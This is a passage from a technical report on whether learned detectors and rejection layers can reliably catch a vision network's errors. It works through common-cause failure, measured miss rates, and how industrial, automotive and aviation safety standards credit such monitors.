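IEC 61508-6 offers a way to put a number on shared causes. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. For two similar channels that each fail with probability *p*, a simple version of the model is

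P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *β* is 0.05, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and the coincidental part is about 0.9 in a million. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would give only 1 in a million, so the total is roughly 50 times that. If both channels become ten times as reliable and *β* stays the same, the total falls by a factor of about ten rather than a hundred.

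Engineers find *β* by answering questions about factors such as the physical separation of the channels, their diversity, experience with the design and environmental testing. The answers earn points, and a table converts the total into *β*. For a pair of channels, *β* ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units, such as the computers that process the signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators.

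The annex containing these tables limits the method to hardware-related common-cause failures. The method ties shared failures to the rate of random hardware failures, but a learned network's errors are systematic. A network and a detector could score well for having separate cabinets, cables and power supplies even if both were developed using the same mislabelled images.

In the earlier example of hard and easy demands, the share of one channel's failures that coincided with the other's ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so the tables could be far off. In measured results, the three runway detectors together missed 52% of the network's errors. Some of those misses may reflect weak detection rather than a shared cause, but a developer who had taken 10% from the tables as the share of errors that would get through would have underestimated it by a factor of five.

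The best argument for using the tables anyway is that a rough allowance is safer than assuming independence. In the calculation above, *β* would have to be 0.1%, a fifth of the lowest value in the tables, for the shared part to be as small as 1 in a million. This is a good reason not to claim independence too readily, but it does not justify using 5%, or any other value from the tables, for learned errors.

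Developers still have to measure the detector's miss rate on the model's own errors. The tables still suit the two channels' hardware, including processors and power supplies.

### Which causes can blind which detectors

In the table below, "yes" means the cause can make detectors of that family accept an error by the main model. "Partly" means this happens only for some designs or some errors. "No" means the cause does not directly affect the family, though its detectors may still miss the error. The entries follow from the mechanisms described above, not from measurements, and assume that rule checks use different sensors from the main model.

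| Shared cause | Rule checks | Raw-image detectors | Feature detectors | Output scores | Consistency checks | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken specification or ODD | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same sensor and preprocessing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Same training data and labels | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Feature collapse in the main model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
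| Threshold tuned on selection data | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Shared computer, compiler or number format | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed adversary | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

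## How can diversity between the model and the detector be measured?

Developers can list how the detector differs from the main model before running either. The two may use different sensors, training data or methods, and different teams may have built them. These differences are diversity by construction. Diversity in behaviour means the two fail on different demands, and only this kind prevents accidents. To measure it, developers have to run both on the same demands and count the failures they share.

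Diversity by construction is evidence for diversity in behaviour because it removes possible shared causes of failure, such as a common camera. It isn't proof, because Knight and Leveson's programs were written separately and still failed together. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that we can say very little in advance about a particular pair of programs. Some pairs never fail on the same demand, while in others one program fails whenever the other does. More separation isn't always better. If one team finds a mistake in the specification, telling the other team makes their work less separate but may remove a fault that both programs would have had.

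### The miss rate on model errors

The relevant measure is *m* from the earlier braking calculation, the detector's miss rate on the main model's errors. The value of *m* expected under independence depends on the kind of detector. If a novelty detector's decisions were independent of the model's errors, *m* would equal its acceptance rate on all inputs. For example, a detector that accepts 90% of images at random misses 90% of the errors. Independence is therefore a bad result for a novelty detector, which should accept inputs the model gets wrong much less often than inputs it gets right.

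The detector may instead be a second network that does the same job, with the system rejecting any input on which the two disagree. Independence between the two networks' errors is then an optimistic benchmark, as it would mean that the second network is wrong no more often on inputs the main model gets wrong than on other inputs.

The double-fault rate, a standard measure for any two channels, is the share of all cases in which both fail. For a model and its detector, this is the residual hazard. The rate can fall even when the detector gets worse. If a model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the detector misses half of those errors, the double-fault rate is 5%. If retraining reduces the model's errors to 4% and the detector misses them all, the rate is 4%. Dividing the double-fault rate by the model's error rate gives *m*, the share of the model's errors that the detector misses, which rises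 from 50% to 100% in this example.

When images contain several objects, the measured diversity also depends on whether failures are counted by image or by object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two networks both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both networks have failed if failures are counted by image, but they share only one failure out of three if failures are counted by object. Nagao and Machida propose counting by object and averaging over the images, which shows where the networks complement each other.

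### The runway detectors

The published runway figures allow a test of whether the three detectors miss the same errors. Dario and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves. The main model was wrong on 0.202 of the images. The landing cone alone left a residual hazard of 0.156, the image properties 0.161 and box abstraction 0.162, so their miss rates on the model's errors were about 77%, 80% and 80%. If the misses were independent once the model had made an error, all three detectors would miss

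0.772 × 0.797 × 0.802 ≈ 0.494

of the errors, which would leave a residual hazard of 0.202 × 0.494, or about 0.100. The observed figure was 0.105. The same calculation works for each pair:

| Detectors in use | Residual hazard if misses were independent | Observed residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cone and image properties | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Cone and box abstraction | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Image properties and box abstraction | 0.129 | 0.131 |
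| All three | 0.100 | 0.105 |

For all three detectors, the number of missed errors is 232 instead of 221. If the images were independent, this count would typically vary by about five by chance, so the detectors may tend slightly to miss the same errors. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the 2,212 images show only 79 runways.

The residual hazard would have been 0.156 if the detectors' misses had overlapped as much as possible, and 0.075 if no two detectors had caught the same error. The observed value, 0.105, is close to what independent misses would give. This suggests that the three detectors, which use different signals (flight data, pixel statistics and the network's internal values), shared no large blind spot on these images.

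However, detectors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently of each other, and two of these three did little better than random rejection. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the detectors catch errors well.

It also reveals almost nothing about rare cases. Suppose that 1 model error in 1,000 is of a kind that every detector misses. A test with 447 errors would probably contain none of these. Such errors would hardly affect the total with detectors this weak, but they would matter a great deal with better ones. If three detectors each missed 5% of errors independently, all three would miss about 1 error in 8,000. Adding the errors that every detector misses would make the joint miss rate about nine times as high.

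### Networks that check other networks

Researchers have long tried to build neural networks that fail on different inputs. Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, assumed that no single network would be entirely correct, so they trained more networks than they needed and chose a subset whose errors would do the least harm in combination. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, applied a similar idea to diagnosing faults in a diesel engine and looked for networks with as few coincident failures as possible.

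Later experiments measured how far such networks are from independence. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. A simple network misread 160 digits, and a more elaborate one of a different design misread 42. If their errors were independent, the expected number of digits misread by both would be less than one. The published rates imply that both misread 25. They gave the same wrong answer on 19 of these, so comparing their answers would not reveal those errors.

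The same pair's miss rate depends heavily on which network is the main model. If the accurate network is the main model, it makes 42 errors and the simple network misses 19 of them, or 45%. If the simple network is the main model, it makes 160 errors and the accurate network misses 19 of them, or 12%. Two versions of the simple network that differed only in the precision of their internal values gave the same wrong answer on 112 digits, so one version would miss 70% of the other's 160 errors.

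*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) varies the differences between two networks one at a time and measures the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 for two networks with the same design and training data. Changing the design and the method of setting the initial weights left it at 0.71, although the two designs differed by only one layer. Training on separate data reduced it to 0.58. These networks each misclassified about 10% of letters, so a correlation of 0.58 means that about 62% of one network's errors were shared by the other, compared with 10% if they failed independently.

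Adding more networks helped much less than it would have if their errors were independent. Five separately trained networks were each wrong on about 9% of the letters, and all five were wrong on about 4%. With independent errors, all five would be wrong on about 6 letters in a million.

Different inputs helped more. When five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was only 0.24. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Different angles only roughly imitate different sensors, and the task was harder, with individual error rates between 18% and 30%.

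Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with a penalty for sharing errors. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Much stronger penalties brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A low correlation is therefore not a sufficient goal, because developers can achieve it by making the networks less accurate.

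Their results also suggest that confident errors are the most widely shared. Correlations were close to 1 for the letters both networks were most certain about, and between 0.25 and 0.45 for those they were least certain about. The most certain groups probably contained very few errors, so the values near 1 are imprecise. If the pattern holds, detectors that rely on low confidence or disagreement would miss these shared errors.

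More recent studies of vision models have had similar results. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that similar designs tend to produce similar errors on images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined whether models keep a wrong answer after the image is altered. In one group of tests, models kept 61% of the wrong answers that most other kinds of model also gave, but only 27% of those that few others gave. In a second group, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison does not control for the models' confidence, so agreement itself may not be the cause. Still, a detector that checks whether small changes to an image change the answer may be weakest on the errors that a second network would also miss.

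A person who reviews the same camera image probably shares fewer errors with the model than a second network would, but is not an independent check. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a measure of agreement that is 0 when two observers are right and wrong together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they are always right and wrong together. Between people and vision models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

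### Collecting enough model errors

A detector that catches 300 separate model errors without a miss supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. A better main model makes such errors scarcer, so collecting them takes longer:

| Main model's error rate | Average number of demands needed to collect 300 errors | Joint failure rate that a clean result supports |
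|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the runway test | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 3 million | 1 in a million |

As in the braking example, a direct test of the complete system would need about as many demands. Someone also has to label the images to find the errors. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling costs between €0.78 and €22.50 per image, so the 300,000 images in the third row would cost between about €230,000 and €6.8 million to label.

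Measuring the correlation instead does not avoid the problem. If two channels each fail with a small probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*².

If the model and the detector each fail with probability *p* = 1 in 1,000, a correlation *ρ* of 0.01 between their failures raises the joint failure rate from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. To justify multiplying the two probabilities, developers would have to show that *ρ* is no larger than about *p*. Gottschalk and colleagues prove that showing this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing that an automated car is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two channels known to be independent would reduce this to 52 million, but two with a correlation of 0.01 would need 37 billion.

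As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agree more often when both are wrong. Vision models may behave differently, but training plausibly removes the easy errors and leaves errors on inputs that are difficult for every network.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found a related effect in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), using a detector that was not the same kind of network. They simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a monitor that used its own laser sensor and could apply the brakes. They saved the network at several stages of training and recorded each version's trips until it crashed. They then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before each crash. Further training sometimes reduced the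 share of crashes that the monitor prevented. In some cases the network alone became safer, but the car with both network and monitor became less safe. A monitor's miss rate measured on errors from an earlier version of the network can therefore be wrong for the current version.

### Manufactured errors

Because real errors are scarce, developers may want to create them. One way is fault injection, such as corrupting the network's stored values. This can test the response to a damaged memory chip, but Popov and Strigini's objection about design faults applies to the mistakes a trained network makes on intact hardware.

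Synthetic shifts, such as the artificial fog, blur and noise in the runway tests, can produce errors quickly without changing the network, but the miss rate measured on them can be misleading. In heavy noise, the image-property detector caught all of the network's roughly 1,800 errors by rejecting every image. That result alone would support a miss rate below 0.2%, but the same detector missed 80% of the errors on ordinary images.

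The mix of test conditions can change whether two detectors appear to miss the same errors. On ordinary images, the image properties and box abstraction together missed slightly more errors than independence would predict. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and very noisy images, they would miss fewer than predicted (0.066 instead of 0.074), because the image properties catch every error in the noisy images, where box abstraction is weakest.

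Synthetic tests are more useful if developers keep the conditions separate. Let *mₖ* be the miss rate in condition *k*, and *wₖ* the share of the model's errors in service that occur in that condition. The overall miss rate is then

*m* = Σₖ *wₖmₖ*.

Synthetic images can provide estimates of *mₖ* if they resemble the real condition closely enough, but the shares *wₖ* have to come from recordings of real use. The image-property detector would miss about 40% of the runway network's errors if half of them occurred in heavy noise and half on ordinary images, but about 79% if only 1 in 100 occurred in heavy noise.

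## What do industrial and automotive safety standards require?

None of the main industrial and automotive safety standards sets a maximum miss rate for a rejection layer. Developers have to apply rules to the layer that were written for relays, conventional software or whole vehicles. The most general standard, IEC 61508, covers safety functions built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Newer documents on AI supplement these two standards but do not replace them. Hodge and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that existing standards do not adequately address the safety problems of autonomous systems.

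### Safety integrity levels

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. IEC has scheduled the final vote on its replacement to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The standard defines each SIL by two ranges:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
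| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first range applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, and the second to functions that face demands more often or work continuously. A rejection layer faces a demand whenever the main model makes a dangerous error, so the model's error rate determines which range applies. Suppose that a warehouse robot runs day and night and that its fallback always works. If its model makes a dangerous error once in two years, the first range applies, and a SIL 1 layer must detect at least 90% of the errors. If the model makes one every 100 hours, the second range applies, and the layer may miss at most one error in 100,000 hours, so it must detect at least 99.9% of the errors.

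A layer that prevented half of all accidents would be valuable, but developers could not claim any SIL for it because its pfd of 0.5 is too high for SIL 1. The lowest target IEC allows for a single safety-related system, even one with several channels, is one failure in 100,000 demands or one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

### Credit for a careful process

Engineers can use records of similar parts to calculate how often hardware will wear out. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 instead uses a grade called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident an assessor can be that a part's design is good enough for a function of the matching SIL. It depends on how developers specify, design, review and test the part, and the requirements become stricter at each level. Developers who meet every requirement for SIL 3 can use the allowance mentioned at the start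 to claim a pfd below 1 in 1,000, although nobody has measured how often systematic faults would make the function fail.

This is reasonable for conventional software, whose systematic failures mostly come from mistakes in the specification or the code. Careful work prevents many of these mistakes and finds others. A learned detector can miss a taxiway image without any such mistake. Even if training went as planned and the program computes the score correctly, the image's score can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

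Some recommended methods reveal little about a learned function. From SIL 2 upwards, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends tests that execute every statement in a program. A neural network puts every image through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test image can execute nearly all of its statements. Coverage would be the same for a well-trained network and one with random weights.

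Taken literally, the allowance would let a team claim a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000 for the three runway detectors, even though they miss 52% of the network's errors. The team would only have to program the detectors without mistakes and follow every procedure for SIL 3.

The standard does require developers to first specify what the safety function has to achieve, and then to validate the finished system against that specification. If the specification requires the layer to catch 99.9% of dangerous errors, the runway detectors fail, however well the team wrote the program. Supporting a 99.9% claim at 95% confidence would require the layer to catch 2,995 dangerous model errors without a miss, by the earlier calculation, and a better development process cannot replace those tests. The allowance misleads when the specification describes only a calculation, such as "reject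 the image if any feature lies outside its stored limits".

### Spare hardware

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of hardware faults a system can have and still perform its safety function. A single processor has a tolerance of 0, and two processors that can each trigger the fallback have a tolerance of 1. IEC 61508 limits the SIL that can be claimed based on this number and the safe failure fraction, which is the share of hardware failures that either do no harm or are detected by automatic self-tests. For complex parts such as microprocessors, a fraction between 90% and 99% allows a claim of up to SIL 2 with one processor and SIL 3 with two.

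Running a copy of the detector on a second processor does not help with the taxiway image, because both copies miss it. Developers also cannot count the model errors the detector catches towards the safe failure fraction, which covers only random hardware failures. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe a processor as suitable for SIL 3 functions even if the detector running on it misses half of the model's errors. In the draft third edition, IEC notes that the SIL concept can apply to hardware running any class of AI algorithm, including a class whose algorithms are outside the draft's scope.

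### Separating the model from the layer

IEC 61508 allows developers to leave a machine's ordinary control system outside the safety-related part. Developers could treat the main model as the control system and the rejection layer as the safety-related system that guards against the model's errors. They would then not have to certify the model.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets conditions for leaving the control system that contains the model outside the safety-related system. Developers must support the control system's claimed failure rate with data, and they may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If the model achieved that rate and the layer that detects its errors missed 1 in 100 of them, an undetected error would occur once in 10 million hours. The control system must also be separate from and independent of the safety-related system.

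When developers divide the required risk reduction among several systems, they may treat two of them as independent only if the systems:

- are unlikely to fail at the same time, given the level of safety required;
- achieve their result in different ways;
- use different technologies;
- share no part or service, such as a power supply, whose failure would make both fail dangerously;
- share no procedures for operation, maintenance or testing.

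The landing-cone check could plausibly meet these conditions if its flight data came from separate equipment. The image-property detector could not, because it shares a camera with the network, and neither could the box abstraction, because it reads the network's internal values. Developers may still use such detectors, but they have to account for the common causes of failure instead of assuming independence.

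The standard also lets developers rate a pair of parts with the same systematic capability (SC) one grade higher than either part, if the parts are sufficiently independent and only a combination of faults in both can defeat the safety function. Developers may do this only once, so two SC 2 parts make an SC 3 combination, but adding a third SC 2 part does not raise it to SC 4. This rule is much more cautious than multiplying probabilities. Two channels with a pfd of 1 in 200 each are at SIL 2, but multiplying their pfds gives 1 in 40,000, which is in the range for SIL 4.

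The rule is of little use for a neural network with a rejection layer, because both parts must already have a systematic capability rating. If developers cannot establish one for the network, the rejection layer must have the full systematic capability by itself.

### AI in the third edition

The 2010 edition's tables of software techniques mention AI only as a way to correct faults, and recommend against using it for this purpose at SIL 2 and above. The 2025 draft of the third edition covers AI more generally. It applies to class I AI software, and to class II software in combination with a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to class III algorithms. IEC still lists a clarification of the scope for AI among the third edition's main changes, although the wording may have changed since the draft.

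IEC has made other changes that could affect a rejection layer. It has added requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures to the part on hardware and systems, and written separate guidance on data-driven systems for the part on software.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the same text as an Indian standard. It distinguishes three classes:

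- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

Parts of one system can fall into different classes. The program that runs a neural network may be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. A simple model whose values engineers chose by hand can be in class I, a description that would fit the landing-cone check. For box abstraction, the comparison with stored limits seems to belong in class I, but the limits came from training.

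A second scale describes how the system uses the technology. Rejection layers could appear at most of its levels:

| Level of use | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI in a safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A learned detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | AI in a safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | A learned detector that only gives a diagnostic warning |
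| B1, B2 | AI used only in development, for a function that can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically | A learned tool that proposes the limits for a rule check |
| C | AI outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An extra detector that the safety case does not rely on |
| D | AI kept apart so that it cannot affect the safety function | A voice assistant on an isolated part of the computer |

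Existing standards suffice for class I technology at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at every level except D. For class III, the report identifies no adequate methods at levels A1 to C. This applies even to a detector that earns no credit at level C, which is sensible because the detector could still cause needless braking. Except at level D, the scheme also assumes that learning stops before deployment, so it does not cover a detector that keeps updating its criteria for familiar images on the road.

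Most learned detectors with an automatic fallback would be at level A1, so their prospects for certification depend on whether they are in class II or class III. The definitions are little help to an assessor deciding between the two, because they distinguish the classes by whether adequate methods exist, which is what the assessor needs to determine.

### Supervision and diversity

TR 5469 describes three designs for containing an AI component's errors. The first is a rejection layer, in which a monitor detects a possible failure and switches to a simpler backup, such as a conventional controller or a power cut. The second uses a conventional safety function to limit the component's output to a safe range, for instance by capping a robot's speed near people. The third combines the outputs of several AI components.

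The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially if each input contains many values. It also recommends checking that the backup can still reach a safe state, since a moving machine cannot stop instantly. If limits on the output are too tight, the component just reproduces the limiter's behavior and developers lose the benefit of using AI.

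The monitor may itself use AI. If it does, developers should consider how independent it is of the main component when they justify the design, but the text does not specify how much independence is enough. Limiting this advice to AI monitors is questionable, because a conventional monitor can also fail if it uses the same faulty camera as the main component.

Developers can make components more diverse by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or hardware, or by framing the problem differently. This list covers many of the shared causes described earlier. The report is less convincing about what such differences achieve. The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained separately were often wrong on the same test cases, which the report describes as unlikely for separately trained models. The report also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks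 have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can test only the conditions its designers included.

Its advice on statistics is more useful for a rejection layer. Developers should derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the confidence they need. They can include rare but harmful events more often than these occur in use, so that each event's share of the test set reflects its risk. The measured error rate applies only if the test data resemble the data in service.

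### The planned requirements

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, and its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the committee registered part 1 as a project in May 2024, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists German projects for parts 1 and 2 from February 2025. The committee comment period for part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and a committee draft still needs further approval before publication.

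The wording of part 1 will matter more than that of most companion documents because the draft of IEC 61508 makes class II software depend on it. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Its scope includes architectures, and it treats AI used within a safety function, such as a learned detector, separately from a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, such as a rule check. The published scope does not specify how much diversity a detector needs or what miss rate would be acceptable.

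### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) grades safety requirements for road vehicles by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm. Requirements below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

Consider a driverless car that must brake when a pedestrian is in its path. A collision could kill, pedestrians are common and there is no driver to intervene, so the requirement would be ASIL D. Developers may split it between two sufficiently independent elements in one of three ways:

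| First element | Second element |
|---|---|
| ASIL C(D) | ASIL A(D) |
| ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) |
| ASIL D(D) | QM(D) |

For example, an ASIL D braking requirement can be split between a camera with a neural network and a radar with conventional software, each able to apply the brakes. Developers would build each to ASIL B(D), where the letter in brackets shows the original level. Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so a radar that detected only cars would not qualify. If both elements send their commands through one brake controller, that controller stays at ASIL D because nothing duplicates it. Splitting the requirement does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

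Developers have to support the split with the dependent-failure analysis described earlier. If they cannot show sufficient independence, both elements keep ASIL D.

The third option looks most attractive for a rejection layer, because the neural network would need only quality management while the layer would carry ASIL D. ISO 26262 favours giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it guards. But the layer must prevent the harm whenever the network fails. A detector that catches half of the network's errors does not meet this condition, even if its software satisfies every ASIL D requirement.

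The second option requires developing the network to ASIL B, which again raises the difficulty of applying software rules to a trained model. The levels are also grades of rigour rather than probabilities, so a successful split does not show that the two elements' failure rates can be multiplied.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which include gaps in the specification and limits on performance. For example, a network may fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing even though the network and the camera both work as designed. The dark clothing is a triggering condition, the standard's term for a condition that exposes an insufficiency.

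Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and search for unknown ones through further testing. They then judge whether the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance. Developers can claim credit for a rejection layer as one of the design changes, in proportion to the risk it removes. They must also count the harm from needless braking.

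This approach suits a learned detector better than integrity levels do because it concerns what happens on the road. However, it provides no standard way to convert the detector's miss rate into a SIL or ASIL, and developers must decide how representative their tests are.

In December 2024, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI and extends the approach of ISO 21448, so that one safety argument can cover software faults, hardware faults and wrong outputs from a correctly built network. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the training data and monitor the system in service. A rejection layer can be one of the protective measures in this argument, but developers have to justify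 its miss rate themselves.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is based on the safety case. It lists hazards and weaknesses that the safety case must address, including departures from the ODD, but mostly lets developers choose their methods. They can claim credit for a rejection layer if their evidence supports it. This flexibility suits new technology, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same detector because the standard sets no pass mark.

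| Standard | Edition or stage | Credit open to a rejection layer | Matter left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition; final vote on the third due to close in November 2026 | A SIL for the whole safety function | How a learned detector can meet the requirements on systematic faults |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, guidance only | A recognised design for containing errors | Required independence and miss rate |
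| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 closed committee comments in April 2026 | Planned requirements for class II AI | Depends on the final text |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | One side of a split ASIL requirement | Errors that occur without a malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Reduction of the remaining risk | Conversion of a miss rate into an integrity level |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | A protective measure in the AI safety argument | The acceptable miss rate |
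| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Any claim that the safety case supports | The pass mark |

### Two ways to assess the same detector

A developer could present a learned detector as conventional software. With box abstraction, for example, the developer can specify the comparisons exactly, prove that the program carries them out and treat the stored limits as configuration data. The draft of IEC 61508's software part offers some support for this approach, because it includes an annex on systems configured by application data.

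Engineers have long used the same railway signalling program at many stations by giving each installation its own table of tracks, points and signals. An inspector can find wrong entries by comparing the table with a plan of the station. There is no equivalent plan for checking the limits in box abstraction. Treating the detector as conventional software therefore leaves out these limits, which are the part most likely to cause a miss.

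The alternative is to treat the trained limits as an AI element that needs evidence of its own performance. Developers must then measure the miss rate on the main model's errors, show that the test conditions match those in use, and state the test's limits in their claim. This takes more work, and IEC 61508 does not yet explain how a measured miss rate should count towards a SIL. It is still the better approach for learned detectors, because the conventional evidence would be the same for a detector that caught nearly every error as for one that caught almost none.

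Conventional assessment can be enough for a rule check whose limits follow from the hazard itself, such as the mobile robot's braking-distance check. If developers want credit for misplaced boxes that the landing-cone check catches, they have to measure how many it catches, as they would for a learned detector.

Many layers will need both kinds of assessment. Developers can apply the conventional rules to the comparison program, the switch and the processor, and collect performance evidence for the trained limits and the threshold. The weakest part limits the SIL they can claim for the whole layer. If tests support a miss rate of 1 in 20 for the detector, they can claim no more than SIL 1, even if the processor and program are good enough for SIL 3.

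## What do aviation authorities and European law require?

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to monitor a neural network's inputs and outputs in operation, but leaves them to derive the permitted miss rate from their own safety assessment. EASA published Issue 2 of this guidance, a concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

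Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system may act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. A runway rejection layer that only warns the pilot would fit Level 1, and one that starts a go-around but lets the pilot cancel it would fit Level 2. Just above the ground, the pilot would have almost no time to cancel the go-around, so it is doubtful whether Level 2 still describes the system at that height.

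### Learning assurance

Developers of conventional aircraft software write requirements, trace the code back to them and test it against them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that standards built on this approach, such as DO-178, are insufficient for AI because AI development starts from data. EASA therefore adds learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will work on inputs it has not seen.

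The process has these main steps:

1. Define the requirements and the ODD.
2. Collect, label and check the data, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network and verify it.
4. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify the converted version.
5. Check the data, the learning process and the results against the requirements.

Verifying the converted version matters for a detector too, because rounding a stored limit to a 16-bit number, as in the earlier box example, can change which images the detector accepts.

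Like IEC 61508, a conventional aviation safety assessment assigns failure rates to hardware but not to software. EASA says developers of a learned component should use its measured performance to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure occurs, if the assessment is quantitative. They should also allow for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate in development and the rate on unseen data. For example, if the assessment permits errors on 1% of inputs and the gap could be 0.4 percentage points, the network may be wrong on at most 0.6% of inputs in development. This approach suits a learned detector better than the allowance in IEC 61508.

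### The ODD and the meaning of novelty

EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which belongs to the learned component, from the operational domain of the whole system. An aircraft's landing system might be designed for day and night, while its runway-detection network is designed only for daylight. At night, the system should continue to work by other means, such as a radio landing aid. Outside the operational domain, the system cannot perform its function at all, and EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the aircraft safe.

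An ODD in EASA's sense includes the permitted range of each parameter, how often different values occur, and how the parameters depend on each other. For instance, a landing speed that is acceptable in one wind may be outside the ODD in another.

The frequencies matter because a network's error rate can change even if every input stays within range. Suppose the runway network is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and 5% of images with a low sun ahead. If low sun occurs on 10% of approaches, the overall error rate is 1.4%. If a new winter timetable raises that share to 40%, the error rate rises to 2.6%, although no single image is unusual. A monitor can detect this only by keeping a record of many approaches.

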